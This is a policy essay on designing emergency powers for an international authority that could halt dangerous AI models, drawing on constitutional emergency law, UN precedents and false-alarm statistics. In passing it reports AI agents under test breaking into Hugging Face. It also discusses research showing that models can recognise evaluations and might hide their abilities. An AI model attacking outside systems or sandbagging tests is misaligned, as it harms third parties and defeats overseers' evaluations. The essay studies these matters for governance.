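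Legislators also need to know what the executive has been doing. The escalator gives the executive a stronger motive to hide mistakes, since it must win over more and more of its critics. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to documents. The committees would decide how much to tell the public. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would report within a year.

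South Africa already makes a state of emergency harder to extend after the first extension. Section 37 of its constitution, as Acts Online reproduces it, limits an emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of all members can approve the first extension, of up to three months, and every later one requires 60 percent. The State of Emergency Bill that the South African Government published in 1997 would also let the Assembly disapprove a single regulation without ending the whole emergency.

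Ackerman welcomed the South African clause as the first of its kind, but worried that the majority it requires stops rising at 60 percent. In the 1999 election, the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than it would have needed to renew an emergency alone. A further step at 70 percent, or 280 votes, would have forced it to find support elsewhere. Adrian Vermeule has argued that Ackerman's proposal defeats itself, and Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge have objected to creating any special emergency regime.

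### Would it work with 190 states?

The first stage would suit an assembly fairly well. One or two weeks is probably enough for states to debate an order, provided they keep delegates on call with authority to vote. The order would already be in force, so the debate would not delay the response.

The later stages would work less well. At the 80 percent threshold, 39 states could end an emergency, and the 39 least populous UN members have well under one percent of the world's people. The 54 states of the UN's African Group could end it together, which defenders might welcome as real power for countries that now have little say. But a powerful state that wanted its company's model back in service could also look for 39 governments that depend on its aid or trade. It would have months to find them and would need fewer at each renewal.

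Absences would make renewal harder still. If only 150 of the 190 states voted, even a unanimous vote would fall short of the 152 required. Counting only votes cast would solve that problem, but then 31 of the 150 could end the emergency by voting against renewal. An assembly would also need a minimum turnout, or a few states might decide for everyone.

A more serious problem is that Ackerman treats the end of emergency powers as a return to safety. That makes sense for mass detention, where delay keeps innocent people locked up. But when an order halting a dangerous AI system lapses, the system may start running again. If the danger lasted for a year, opponents of the halt would need fewer and fewer votes to end it, even though the system was no safer. The rule for new emergencies would make this worse, because after a vote fell short of 80 percent, six months would have to pass before a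 simple majority could declare another emergency.

An assembly could keep the escalator for broad measures, such as control of computing power in many countries, and use a different rule for halting a single model. The emergency order to halt a model would lapse after two or three months, and the developer would then have to pass an ordinary safety review before restarting. This would prevent emergency officials from extending their own power and the developer from restarting just by waiting for the order to lapse. For this to work, the states would have to create the review body before the crisis and give it rules that prevent it from keeping a safe model off the market indefinitely.

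### Does prior consent count as a decision right?

Defenders argue that a state has a real say over frontier AI when it votes on the trigger and the permitted measures, because it helps decide what the authority may stop, even though others decide whether a particular model meets the test. This is their answer to critics who may say that a state also needs a vote when the authority halts a model. Tucker argues similarly about central banks that "Democracy comes first" and that a democracy may choose to bind itself. In Tucker's view, the elected assembly's key role after that is to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal the arrangement.

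The answer is persuasive if members can still change their minds. If 190 states adopted a treaty that they could amend only unanimously, one satisfied government could keep the authority's powers in place forever, and the others would have no say after signing. A two-thirds rule for repeal would be easier to meet, but opponents would still need 127 votes. A sunset clause would require supporters to find the votes instead. If renewal required a simple majority of members, 95 states could end the powers by not voting to renew them.

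How a state came to consent also matters. A founding member that could propose changes to the trigger had more say than a state that joined later on terms others had set, or one that signed to avoid losing access to the best models. States that joined in either of these ways would hold a decision right mainly through later votes on renewal and amendment, so they would need to be able to win those votes.

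Prior consent is also more convincing for orders that the members can reverse. After a thirty-day halt, they can still vote to let the model run again. If the authority published the model's weights, no later vote could take them back, so the members would have good reason to keep that decision for themselves.

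## The objection that emergency power stays with the few

A state that votes on the rules for halting AI systems has no vote later, when an official decides that a particular system is dangerous. Critics of pre-authorization think that this later decision matters more, and that delegation gains speed by giving up the broad participation its supporters wanted to protect. They also expect the small body that holds emergency powers to keep them after the crisis.

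### Schmitt and the decision on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt stated the first part of this objection in *Political Theology* (1922): "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He meant an emergency too extreme for ordinary law to handle. According to Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues' *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), a collection of short essays, Schmitt accepted that a constitution can name the person who decides, but denied that it can set procedures for what follows. That person then holds the real power, whatever the constitution says about votes. Schmitt opposed liberal democracy and joined the Nazi Party in 1933, but the problem he described does not depend on his politics.

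Suppose 190 states sign a treaty that lets a five-member authority halt any AI model that poses "an imminent danger of mass harm". Tests then show that two rival models can each help a novice with some of the steps in making a pathogen. The treaty does not specify how many steps amount to an imminent danger, so three of the five members could halt one company's model and leave its rival's running. If the trigger were a set score on a named test, the 190 states would make more of the decision in advance.

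The political scientist Astrid Séville, who wrote the essay on Schmitt in that collection, thinks his account explains little about modern democracies. No recent Western crisis led to the suspension of all legal norms, and she uses Germany's handling of Covid-19 to argue that institutions can hold up well under a well-designed legal framework. This answers Schmitt's claim that law must give way in an emergency, but it does less to address the worry that the five members could favor one company without breaking any rule.

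Schmitt also treated the decision over an emergency as a single one, though a constitution can divide it into several. One body can declare an emergency, another can confirm it, and a third can end it. Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, is an elaborate version of this division.

### Tribe and Gudridge's case against an emergency constitution

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that officials would keep Ackerman's emergency powers within their limits. They expect that having the label "emergency" available would encourage politicians to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. Ackerman had admitted that officials would try to use the powers for "middling crises". Officials who could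 halt AI models would come under similar pressure, because after every serious incident somebody would ask why they had not halted the models.

A country might also spend a good deal of time under emergency rule. If an attack came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, it would be a tenth of the time. Tribe and Gudridge add that after a few false alarms, the public might see each new declaration as an empty political exercise.

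They also think sweeping short-term powers are often the wrong tool. Much of the work that prevents terrorism, such as collating information, is dull and continuous, and officials need narrow powers for it all year. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument, since better routine monitoring at OpenAI might have stopped it and an emergency order would have come too late.

Ackerman left unclear who would define the emergency powers, and when. Legislators who define them in advance may give the president too much power for one crisis and too little for another. If they wait for the crisis, they will be weighing liberty against security when they are most frightened. Tribe and Gudridge draw on Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions to raise the possibility that the escalator's repeated votes might push legislators toward extremes and sweep the undecided along with them.

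Ackerman wants to keep emergency decisions apart from ordinary law so that they do not become precedents for oppression. Tribe and Gudridge's last argument is that lawyers need to remember how earlier officials justified serious wrongs, such as the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, to recognise the next one. There is still little international law on halting AI systems, so an authority would have few past justifications to draw on. It could start building a record by publishing its reasons for each order.

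Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, reports that countries whose constitutions have no emergency provisions declare emergencies significantly more often than similar countries with such provisions. He also reports that governments declare more emergencies where the rules make it easier. Tribe and Gudridge may therefore be right about lax clauses, but a strict clause seems to do better than none. Voigt argues that people would want one because both citizens and politicians tend to overreact to rare disasters, and rules agreed beforehand can restrain them.

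### How governments have used their emergency powers

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, which also has figures on who controls the decision. The percentages below are of the constitutions or countries surveyed, and the surveys differ slightly from row to row.

| Provision | Earlier share | Later share |
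| --- | --- | --- |
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59 (1950) | 81 (2017) |
| The legislature declares it | 4 (1979) | 10 (2010) |
| Another body must approve the declaration | 44 (1950) | 56 (2017) |
| The emergency has a set term, and the legislature must approve any extension | 19 (1979) | 36 (2017) |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during it | 4 (1979) | 15 (2017) |
| Some rights remain protected throughout | 5 (1979) | 26 (2010) |

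Drafters have added checks, but in 2017 about 44 percent of emergency provisions still required no one else's approval. In those countries, Schmitt's description of a single decider is close to accurate. Where approval is required, it usually comes from a chamber of the legislature, though in some countries it comes only from the cabinet.

Constitutional emergency powers have grown. Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution from 0 to 1, with a higher score where the executive can declare an emergency more easily or gains more power by doing so. Voigt reports that the average rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 under its 1957 constitution to 0.51 under its 1969 constitution, which gave the head of government sole power to declare an emergency. The constitutions of democracies and autocracies have the same average score.

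Governments also break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *State of Emergency*, explain that an emergency counts as unlawful if the government ignores the rules for declaring it, exceeds the constitutional limits during it, or continues it beyond the maximum term. Lawful emergencies can concentrate power too, so 13 percent understates the problem. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan used a state of emergency to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in his own favor.

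Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules across the 853 cases, but the pattern reversed during the pandemic. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was better or the emergency provisions were more permissive. The rule-of-law result is surprising, but countries with stronger legal traditions may set themselves stricter rules, which a government in a hurry is more likely to break. In an earlier study, *This Time is Different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many had used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency.

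One study casts doubt on the assumption, central to the case for delegation, that extra powers help officials deal with a crisis. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more extra powers. Basic human rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. In 1930, for example, Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, used a hurricane as an excuse to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and went on to rule for decades.

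The study cannot rule out other explanations, such as worse rescue services in countries that give their executives sweeping powers. The study also scored constitutional texts and did not measure how fast anyone acted, so wide powers may still save time. But defenders of an AI authority cannot assume that more powers will make people safer.

### Ratchet and rollback at the UN Security Council

Unlike national governments, international organisations usually have no army or police. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that they nevertheless take emergency powers. In a crisis, they take on tasks outside their mandates and override the rights of states or individuals, justifying both as necessary. His examples include the World Health Organization during the SARS outbreak and the European Central Bank during the euro crisis.

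He adds that this can happen only if the most powerful members at least tacitly agree, because the organisation depends on their money and support. An emergency authority for frontier AI would therefore find it hard to act against the United States or China, which host the leading developers, but easier to command states without such developers.

Kreuder-Sonnen calls it a ratchet when emergency powers become permanent and a rollback when opponents cut them back. He explains what decides the outcome in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations essay based on his book. Those who gained from the powers try to keep them, and those who lost try to remove them. Which side wins depends on whether other states and the public come to see the powers as proportionate to the threat. Supporters are more persuasive while people still feel threatened and can see that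 the measures work, and opponents are more persuasive when the measures violate widely accepted individual rights.

He tests this on two measures that the Security Council took after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first was Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted less than three weeks later without public debate. It ordered every state to make supporting terrorists a crime, freeze the assets of suspects, tighten border controls and share intelligence. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but this resolution made general law for all UN members, with no end date. Some of the duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that most states had not ratified, so the Council bound those states to duties they had not yet accepted.

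The United States drafted most of the resolution, with some help from Britain. It based the text on US law, so it didn't have to change its own laws, and China and Russia had to change little in theirs. The harm was greatest in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new rules against their domestic opponents. Colombia held a temporary seat on the Council at the time, and its deputy ambassador later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

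In 2004, the Council again made law for all states, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Several states objected that the UN Charter gave it no such power. Supporters dismissed these concerns as "legal niceties". The objections persuaded almost no one who had not already opposed the resolution, and such lawmaking became normal. Fear of terrorism was still strong, and the measures interfered directly only with the rights of states.

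The second measure was a blacklist of terrorism suspects. States had to freeze the assets of everyone on it, and those listed could not appeal to a court or any other body. A Canadian federal judge compared their position to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*. A few campaign groups objected first, and then a group of states, many international lawyers and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe joined them. By the height of the dispute, between 2006 and 2012, the public's sense of crisis had faded.

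The decisive case concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the Council had listed in October 2001. In 2008, the EU's highest court struck down the European measures that applied the listing to him because they violated his fundamental rights. The court had no authority over the Security Council, but the Council relied on governments to freeze the money, and European governments had to obey the court. In 2009, the Council responded by creating an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee agree to keep the name or one member refers the case to the Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012, after eleven years.

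The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both sets of powers, so the balance of power among states cannot explain why only one survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to how intrusive the measures were and how strongly people still felt the threat. But a blacklisted person could sue in Europe, while a state that disliked Resolution 1373 had no comparable court. Access to courts may have mattered as much as persuasion, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

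These cases also do not show how a carefully limited emergency power would fare. The UN Charter lets the Council issue binding orders against threats to peace, but it does not make those orders lapse or give the people they affect a right of appeal. Most international organisations have no emergency rules at all, and Kreuder-Sonnen observes that their emergency measures therefore tend to be informal and secretive. That is a reason to agree on rules beforehand, since states that refuse to create an emergency authority may still end up with one without agreed limits.

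### How Congress lost control of national emergencies

The United States did set limits beforehand, and one of the most important failed. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency can use special powers in many other statutes. In the Act's original form, Congress could end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature, and each chamber had to meet every six months to consider doing so.

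In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions in this way. A measure has legal effect only if it passes both chambers and then goes to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

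After the change, the burden fell on those who wanted to end an emergency. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 members of a 100-member legislature could eventually end one, whereas 34 US senators can keep one going as long as the president agrees with them. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short of two-thirds.

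The Act's other limits did not make up for this. An emergency lapses after a year, but the president alone can renew it, and successive presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. For most of that time, Congress ignored its duty to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. In March 2025, the House majority resolved that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the deadline for forcing a vote on one of Trump's tariff emergencies.

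The courts were a stronger check on those tariffs. In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that a 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let him impose tariffs in response. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists tariffs of up to 25 percent on imports from Canada and Mexico, up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the statute gives the president no power to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The justices did not split along ideological lines (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*).

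The ruling took away one emergency measure, tariffs, but left the emergencies in place. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and imposed tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, an account of the case by the advocacy group Leadership Now Project, says he dropped those tariffs after the ruling but kept the emergency. By July the administration was using other laws to impose tariffs, as Kurtzleben (2026) reports in *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*. A closed list of measures gave the judges a definite limit to enforce, but it could not stop a determined president from looking for another statute.

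### Which safeguards have brought power back

Defenders of pre-authorization can reply that emergency powers often end. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) studied 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries quickly regained their earlier protection of civil liberties. Others took very long, and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

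Narrow powers are therefore the safeguard with the most evidence behind them. Countries that grant fewer emergency powers recover sooner and lose fewer lives in natural disasters, and those with stricter provisions were less likely to see unlawful emergencies during the pandemic. These are only correlations, but they all favor narrow powers. They suggest that an AI authority limited to halting one model for thirty days would be safer than one that could take whatever steps it thought necessary.

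Making an emergency harder to declare also helps, up to a point. Governments with stricter rules for declaring emergencies declare fewer of them and do less harm to human rights. However, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful emergencies were more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, possibly because some governments skip a step that takes too long. The use of decrees during the pandemic suggests that governments were tempted to skip slow steps then too. For an AI authority, it may work better to let an order take effect at once and require a separate body to confirm it within a few days, as Parliament must for emergencies in Canada.

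There is less evidence on sunset clauses. Bjørnskov and Voigt's index does not score them, so results that rely on it cannot show how much they help. The American record shows that a sunset achieves little when the person who holds the powers can renew them. Expiry dates also depend on governments' willingness to give up the powers. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, reported in 2022 that many of its member organisations saw their governments keep Covid powers after the crisis, and gave Hungary as an example. An assembly of states should therefore keep the power to renew emergency powers for itself.

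Outside review succeeded most clearly in the Kadi case, the tariff ruling and the Canadian judgment on the 2022 protests, but it was slow each time. The tariffs lasted up to a year, the Canadian courts took almost four years to settle the matter, and Kadi waited eleven years. The 60-day rule for the blacklist is worth copying because it makes removal the default. If a reviewer found an AI model safe, the halt could end after a week unless a large majority of states voted to continue it. A company would then not have to wait for 190 governments to agree that the authority had made a mistake.

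These safeguards limit how much the authority can do without a vote by states, and for how long, though none of them gives a state a vote on the day of the order.

Resistance is the least dependable check, because its strength depends on who bears the burden. A company whose model the authority had halted would have lawyers, customers and probably a government on its side, so under Kreuder-Sonnen's theory it could probably push back effectively. A standing duty on every state to register large computing clusters and report on their use would resemble Resolution 1373. It would fall on governments more than on identifiable people, and poorer states might find it hardest to comply. Few outsiders would campaign against it, so an emergency rule like this needs a firm expiry date even more than a halt does.

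## The objection that rules written in advance fail in the crisis

Limits on an emergency authority are useful only if officials obey them in a crisis and the rules fit that crisis. Some critics think executives will get around the rules whenever it matters. Oren Gross would rather leave the law unchanged and have officials break it openly in a catastrophe. The trigger for using the authority is also hard to write, because drafters must describe a danger that nobody has seen yet.

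### Executives and old statutes

The law professors Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compared the American responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They think legislatures are badly placed to manage either kind of crisis. Before a crisis, legislators have little motive to write good rules. Once it starts, they have the motive, but a large assembly with committees and two chambers cannot keep up with events. The executive therefore acts first and relies on whatever old statute comes closest to fitting the situation.

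In 1933, President Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to regulate the banks. In 2008, officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed emergency loans but not the purchase of companies, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. An AI authority might stretch its powers in the same way. If a treaty let it "halt a model" and copies were running in forty data centers, its officials might decide that halting the model included seizing the data centers.

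Posner and Vermeule also doubt that laws written to restrain the executive do much. Congress passed several after the Watergate scandal, but public anger cooled, the coalition behind the laws broke up, and Congress lost the will to enforce them. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a Yale Law Journal article, adds that an emergency measure is often politically harder for legislators to undo once it has begun. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presidents have declared more national emergencies since the National Emergencies Act of 1976 than in the decades before it. Some of that increase may be a formality, since the Act requires a declaration before a president can use emergency powers.

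But Congress restrained the executive in both crises that Posner and Vermeule studied. In 2001, the White House asked for open-ended authority to "deter and pre-empt terrorism", and Congress granted authority only against those connected with the attacks. In 2008, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to spend without court review. The House rejected one version of the bill, and the final law allowed some court review, added oversight and released the money in stages. Posner and Vermeule consider these changes marginal because the executive still got most of what it wanted.

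*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of a later book by the two, gives a counterexample. On 25 September 2008, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. Paulson then went down on one knee and pleaded with the Speaker of the House for a new law, because only Congress could provide the money he needed.

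The episode suggests that rules bind an executive best when it depends on others to carry out its orders. An international AI authority would probably depend on governments and cloud companies in this way, and they could refuse an order that went beyond its mandate. But they could also refuse a lawful order, and the government most likely to escape the rules would be the one hosting the dangerous system.

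### Would politicians adopt limits on themselves?

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's remedy could not work if his diagnosis is right. A proposal is self-defeating if, by the proposer's own account, the people who must carry it out have motives, beliefs or political opportunities that would stop them. Ackerman describes politicians who answer each terrorist attack with more repressive laws because the public applauds. Those same politicians would have to enact his escalator of rising majorities, and some would later have to vote against a popular emergency.

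Ackerman can reply that politicians do not panic all the time. South Africa adopted its 60 percent rule after years of emergency rule under apartheid, and Poland adopted its strict time limits after emergency rule in the 1980s. Both countries wrote the limits while people still remembered the abuse. Ackerman admits that amending the US Constitution in this way is a "nonstarter" and hopes for an ordinary statute instead.

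Posner and Vermeule's point about motive weakens the claim that states will agree more easily before a crisis. Uncertainty about who will benefit makes a rule fairer, but it also means no group expects to gain enough to push the rule onto a crowded agenda. Frontier AI is partly an exception. In the earlier example of a shutdown rule, the 98 states that were sure to gain would have a reason to campaign for it, though they would still need the two hosts to sign. A frightening incident might make the hosts willing to sign for a few months, so supporters would benefit from having a draft treaty ready.

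### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that a country can keep emergency powers separate from ordinary law. He cites a US Senate investigation in the 1970s that found nearly 470 emergency laws still in force, after an almost continuous state of emergency since 1933. He would keep the prohibitions absolute, because exceptions written into the law tend to spread and stay, and let the public judge any official who openly broke one. Officials could not be sure the public would approve, so they would have a reason to hold back in less serious cases.

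Gross illustrates this with *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 Supreme Court case. Congress had allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams ordered captains to seize ships coming from them as well. Captain George Little obeyed and captured a Danish-flagged ship coming from a French port. The Court made him pay damages because the president could not authorize what the statute did not, and Congress later reimbursed him. Congress also repaid General Andrew Jackson the $1,000 a judge had fined him in 1815 for ignoring a court order in New Orleans, but only after 29 years.

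Officials now face much less personal risk. Gross acknowledges that the US government almost always pays when one of its officials loses a lawsuit over a constitutional violation. That removes much of the deterrent his model depends on.

Ackerman answers that officials who embraced lawbreaking could stir up more panic and use it to rule arbitrarily and permanently. He would rather have the legislature vote repeatedly while officials are using the powers than approve once afterwards. He also thinks Gross offers a false choice between permanent legal oppression and a lawless police state, because terrorism does not threaten the survival of established democracies. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because some of the AI disasters people fear would threaten a society's survival.

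Gross's model would mostly help those who already control the computers. A president could send officials to shut down a data center and then ask Congress to approve. An international authority would have to rely on others to carry out the shutdown, and a cloud company would be unlikely to obey an order that the authority itself called unlawful. Most states would have no say until the shutdown was over, and might have none even then.

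Gross's demand for candor could still be useful. *Legality and Morality in International Law* (2019) discusses whether the law should stretch to cover every emergency action by a state or whether it is better to admit that some are unlawful. A treaty could require any official who exceeded the mandate to say so within a day. The assembly would then vote to ratify the act or dismiss the official. The act would remain a breach unless the assembly ratified it, so it would not become a precedent by default.

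### Narrow triggers and vague ones

A vague trigger is the simplest way to cover an unforeseen crisis, but it lets whoever applies it decide what counts as an emergency. The National Emergencies Act does not define the term. Weitzman (2021), in *Back to Good*, calls President Trump's 2019 border emergency a pretext for funding his wall. During the drafting of France's Article 16, a working group suggested that it might cover a general strike. President de Gaulle used the article in 1961 against an attempted military revolt in Algeria, which Ackerman considers a reasonable response, but he kept the emergency in force for months after the revolt failed.

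A narrow trigger limits this discretion but can miss the crisis. If states had agreed in 2024 to permit a halt whenever a released model gave users substantial help with a biological weapon, the clause would not have applied in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

Ackerman would allow a government to declare an emergency only after an actual attack. He thinks politicians could nearly always claim a "clear and present danger", because security services always describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret, whereas the public can see that an attack has happened. He rejects a fixed death toll, such as one thousand, as the threshold and would rely on political judgment about whether the attack had killed many civilians and threatened more large attacks. A legislature that disagreed could end the emergency within a week.

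Emergency powers that can be used only after actual harm would often come too late for AI. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack had wound down. If thieves were copying a model's weights, governments that waited until somebody was hurt would miss the days when they could do the most.

Separate rules for different dangers would help, and Ackerman praises Canada for having them. Its emergency declarations lapse unless renewed, after 30 days for public order emergencies, 60 for international emergencies, 90 for natural disasters and 120 for wars. An AI treaty could have one clause for agents attacking outside systems, another for stolen weights and another for dangerous abilities found in tests. A general clause could cover everything else, but require four of the authority's five members to agree and limit any order under it to three days. Among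 existing emergency rules, the WHO's criteria for a health emergency leave a good deal to judgment, while oil-sharing rules have used numerical triggers.

### How often a good test would be wrong

Even a well-chosen trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose that halting a safe model does 1 unit of harm and failing to halt a dangerous one does 50. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) from halting and 50*p* from not halting. Halting is better when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent.

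Now suppose that 1 warning signal in 200 is real, and that a test catches 90 percent of the real ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 20,000 signals, the test flags 90 of the 100 real ones and 995 of the 19,900 harmless ones. So only 90 of the 1,085 flagged signals, or about 8 percent, are real. The authority should still act on a flagged signal, since 8 percent is well above the 2 percent threshold, but about eleven of every twelve halts will be false alarms.

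The table uses invented numbers to compare this policy with three others. The stricter test catches only 60 percent of real crises but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of non-crises.

| Policy | Real crises caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of halts that are justified | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | None | 5,000 |
| Act on every signal | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% | 19,900 |
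| Act on the first test | 90 | 995 | 8% | 1,495 |
| Act on the stricter test | 60 | About 100 | 38% | About 2,100 |

The stricter test gives the authority a much better public record but does more harm overall, because it misses 40 crises instead of 10. An authority worried about its reputation might still choose it.

### What false alarms do to support

If 100 signals arrived each year, the authority using the first test would order five or six halts a year, while a real crisis would occur about once every two years. There is about an even chance that its first eight halts, over a year and a half, would all be mistakes.

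Weather warnings give some idea of what false alarms might do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. PreventionWeb reports a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow warnings. A resident of Carnation, a town in Washington State with a faulty warning siren, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. However, some research on hurricane and tornado warnings has found no clear effect.

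Governments and companies might react less strongly than the public, since they can read the evidence behind an order. But if they ignored only one order in five under the first test, its total cost would rise from 1,495 to about 2,200. The stricter test would then be slightly better, provided everyone still obeyed orders based on it. An authority choosing a trigger therefore has to consider both how accurate the test is and how people will respond to the authority's mistakes.

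Transparency may reduce the damage. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that agencies can use it to limit skepticism. An AI authority could announce from the start that it expects only about one halt in twelve to prove necessary, and explain why it would still order all twelve.

### How reliable are tests of AI models?

Nobody knows the true error rates for AI. Evaluators cannot ask a novice to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use safer substitutes, such as expert questions or parts of the laboratory work, and infer the rest. The results can be ambiguous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model crossed its danger threshold for help with certain weapons, including biological ones. It could no longer rule that out, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same for biological risks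 when it released ChatGPT agent two months later.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A reassuring result is harder to trust if the model can recognise the test, although recognising it does not prove that the model would hide an ability. If the first test in the example caught only half of the real dangers, it would miss 50 crises out of 100 instead of 10.

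Monitoring models can also fail, as it did when OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack. But a record of agents breaking into a server is much easier to interpret than a test score suggesting that they could. This is a reason to allow longer halts for observed attacks than for test scores.

The share of warning signals that are real is the hardest number to estimate, because there have been so few AI crises. With the other numbers unchanged, the authority should act on a flagged signal only if more than about 1 signal in 900 is real. If the figure were 1 in 2,000, fewer than 1 percent of flagged signals would be real, and halting the model would do more harm than good on average. Experts could easily disagree about whether the figure is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, and several years of experience might not settle it.

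### Making mistakes cheaper

Since the authority cannot avoid false alarms, it should make them less disruptive. A graded system would tie stronger measures to stronger evidence. An ambiguous result might require tighter safeguards, the response Anthropic chose in 2025. A flagged test might justify a three-day hold, and a confirmed danger might justify a thirty-day halt. Each level needs a definite action. According to Policy Options, the US government's color-coded terrorism alerts were supposed to give people something to do at every stage, but the government eventually abandoned the system.

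Suppose the three-day hold costs a tenth as much as the full halt, and separate evaluators use it to run a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, both tests will flag 81 of the 100 real crises and about 50 harmless signals. About 62 percent of the full halts would then be justified, and the total cost would fall to about 1,100, even though the authority would miss nine more crises. But if a model could recognise both tests and hide its abilities in each, the second test would add little information. The second group of evaluators should therefore use different methods and should not work for the developer.

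A short hold, like any withdrawal, does little once people have downloaded a model's weights, so open-weight models should be tested before release. Even if the developer can easily restart a model, a three-day hold could do lasting harm if hospitals depended on it, so the order might let hospitals keep using an older version.

Compensation would make mistakes easier to accept. Ackerman wants the government to pay innocent people for time spent in emergency detention, just as it pays landowners when it takes their property for a road. Canada's Emergencies Act already provides for compensation to people injured by emergency measures. If the authority halted a model that was safe, the developer could recover its direct losses, unless it had concealed test results.

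Compensation should come from a fund that all the member states pay into. If it came out of the authority's own budget, the officials would pay for 995 false alarms but get no credit for the 4,500 units of harm they prevented, and they would probably become too reluctant to order halts. Compensation also fits Ackerman's distinction between measures that treat the people affected as unlucky, such as a quarantine, and measures that treat them as enemies. A halt should be like a quarantine, though a government may not see it that way if a rival's officials voted for it.

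### Separating the finding from the decision

The calculation combines a question of fact with a question of values. Experts can estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether a missed crisis is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only ten times as bad, the emergency authority should act when the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the flagged signal in the example would fall just below that threshold. A panel of evaluators could therefore publish a probability, along with its uncertainty range and any dissent, and leave the emergency authority to decide what to do.

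When OpenAI received its early warning in June 2026, the same staff interpreted it and advised on whether to stop their own company's test. An outside panel would have had no stake in the test, but it would not remove disagreement. Posner and Vermeule note that in 2001 and 2008 experts disagreed among themselves and could not adequately explain their views to politicians. If a panel put the danger between 1 and 8 percent, the authority would still have to use its judgment.

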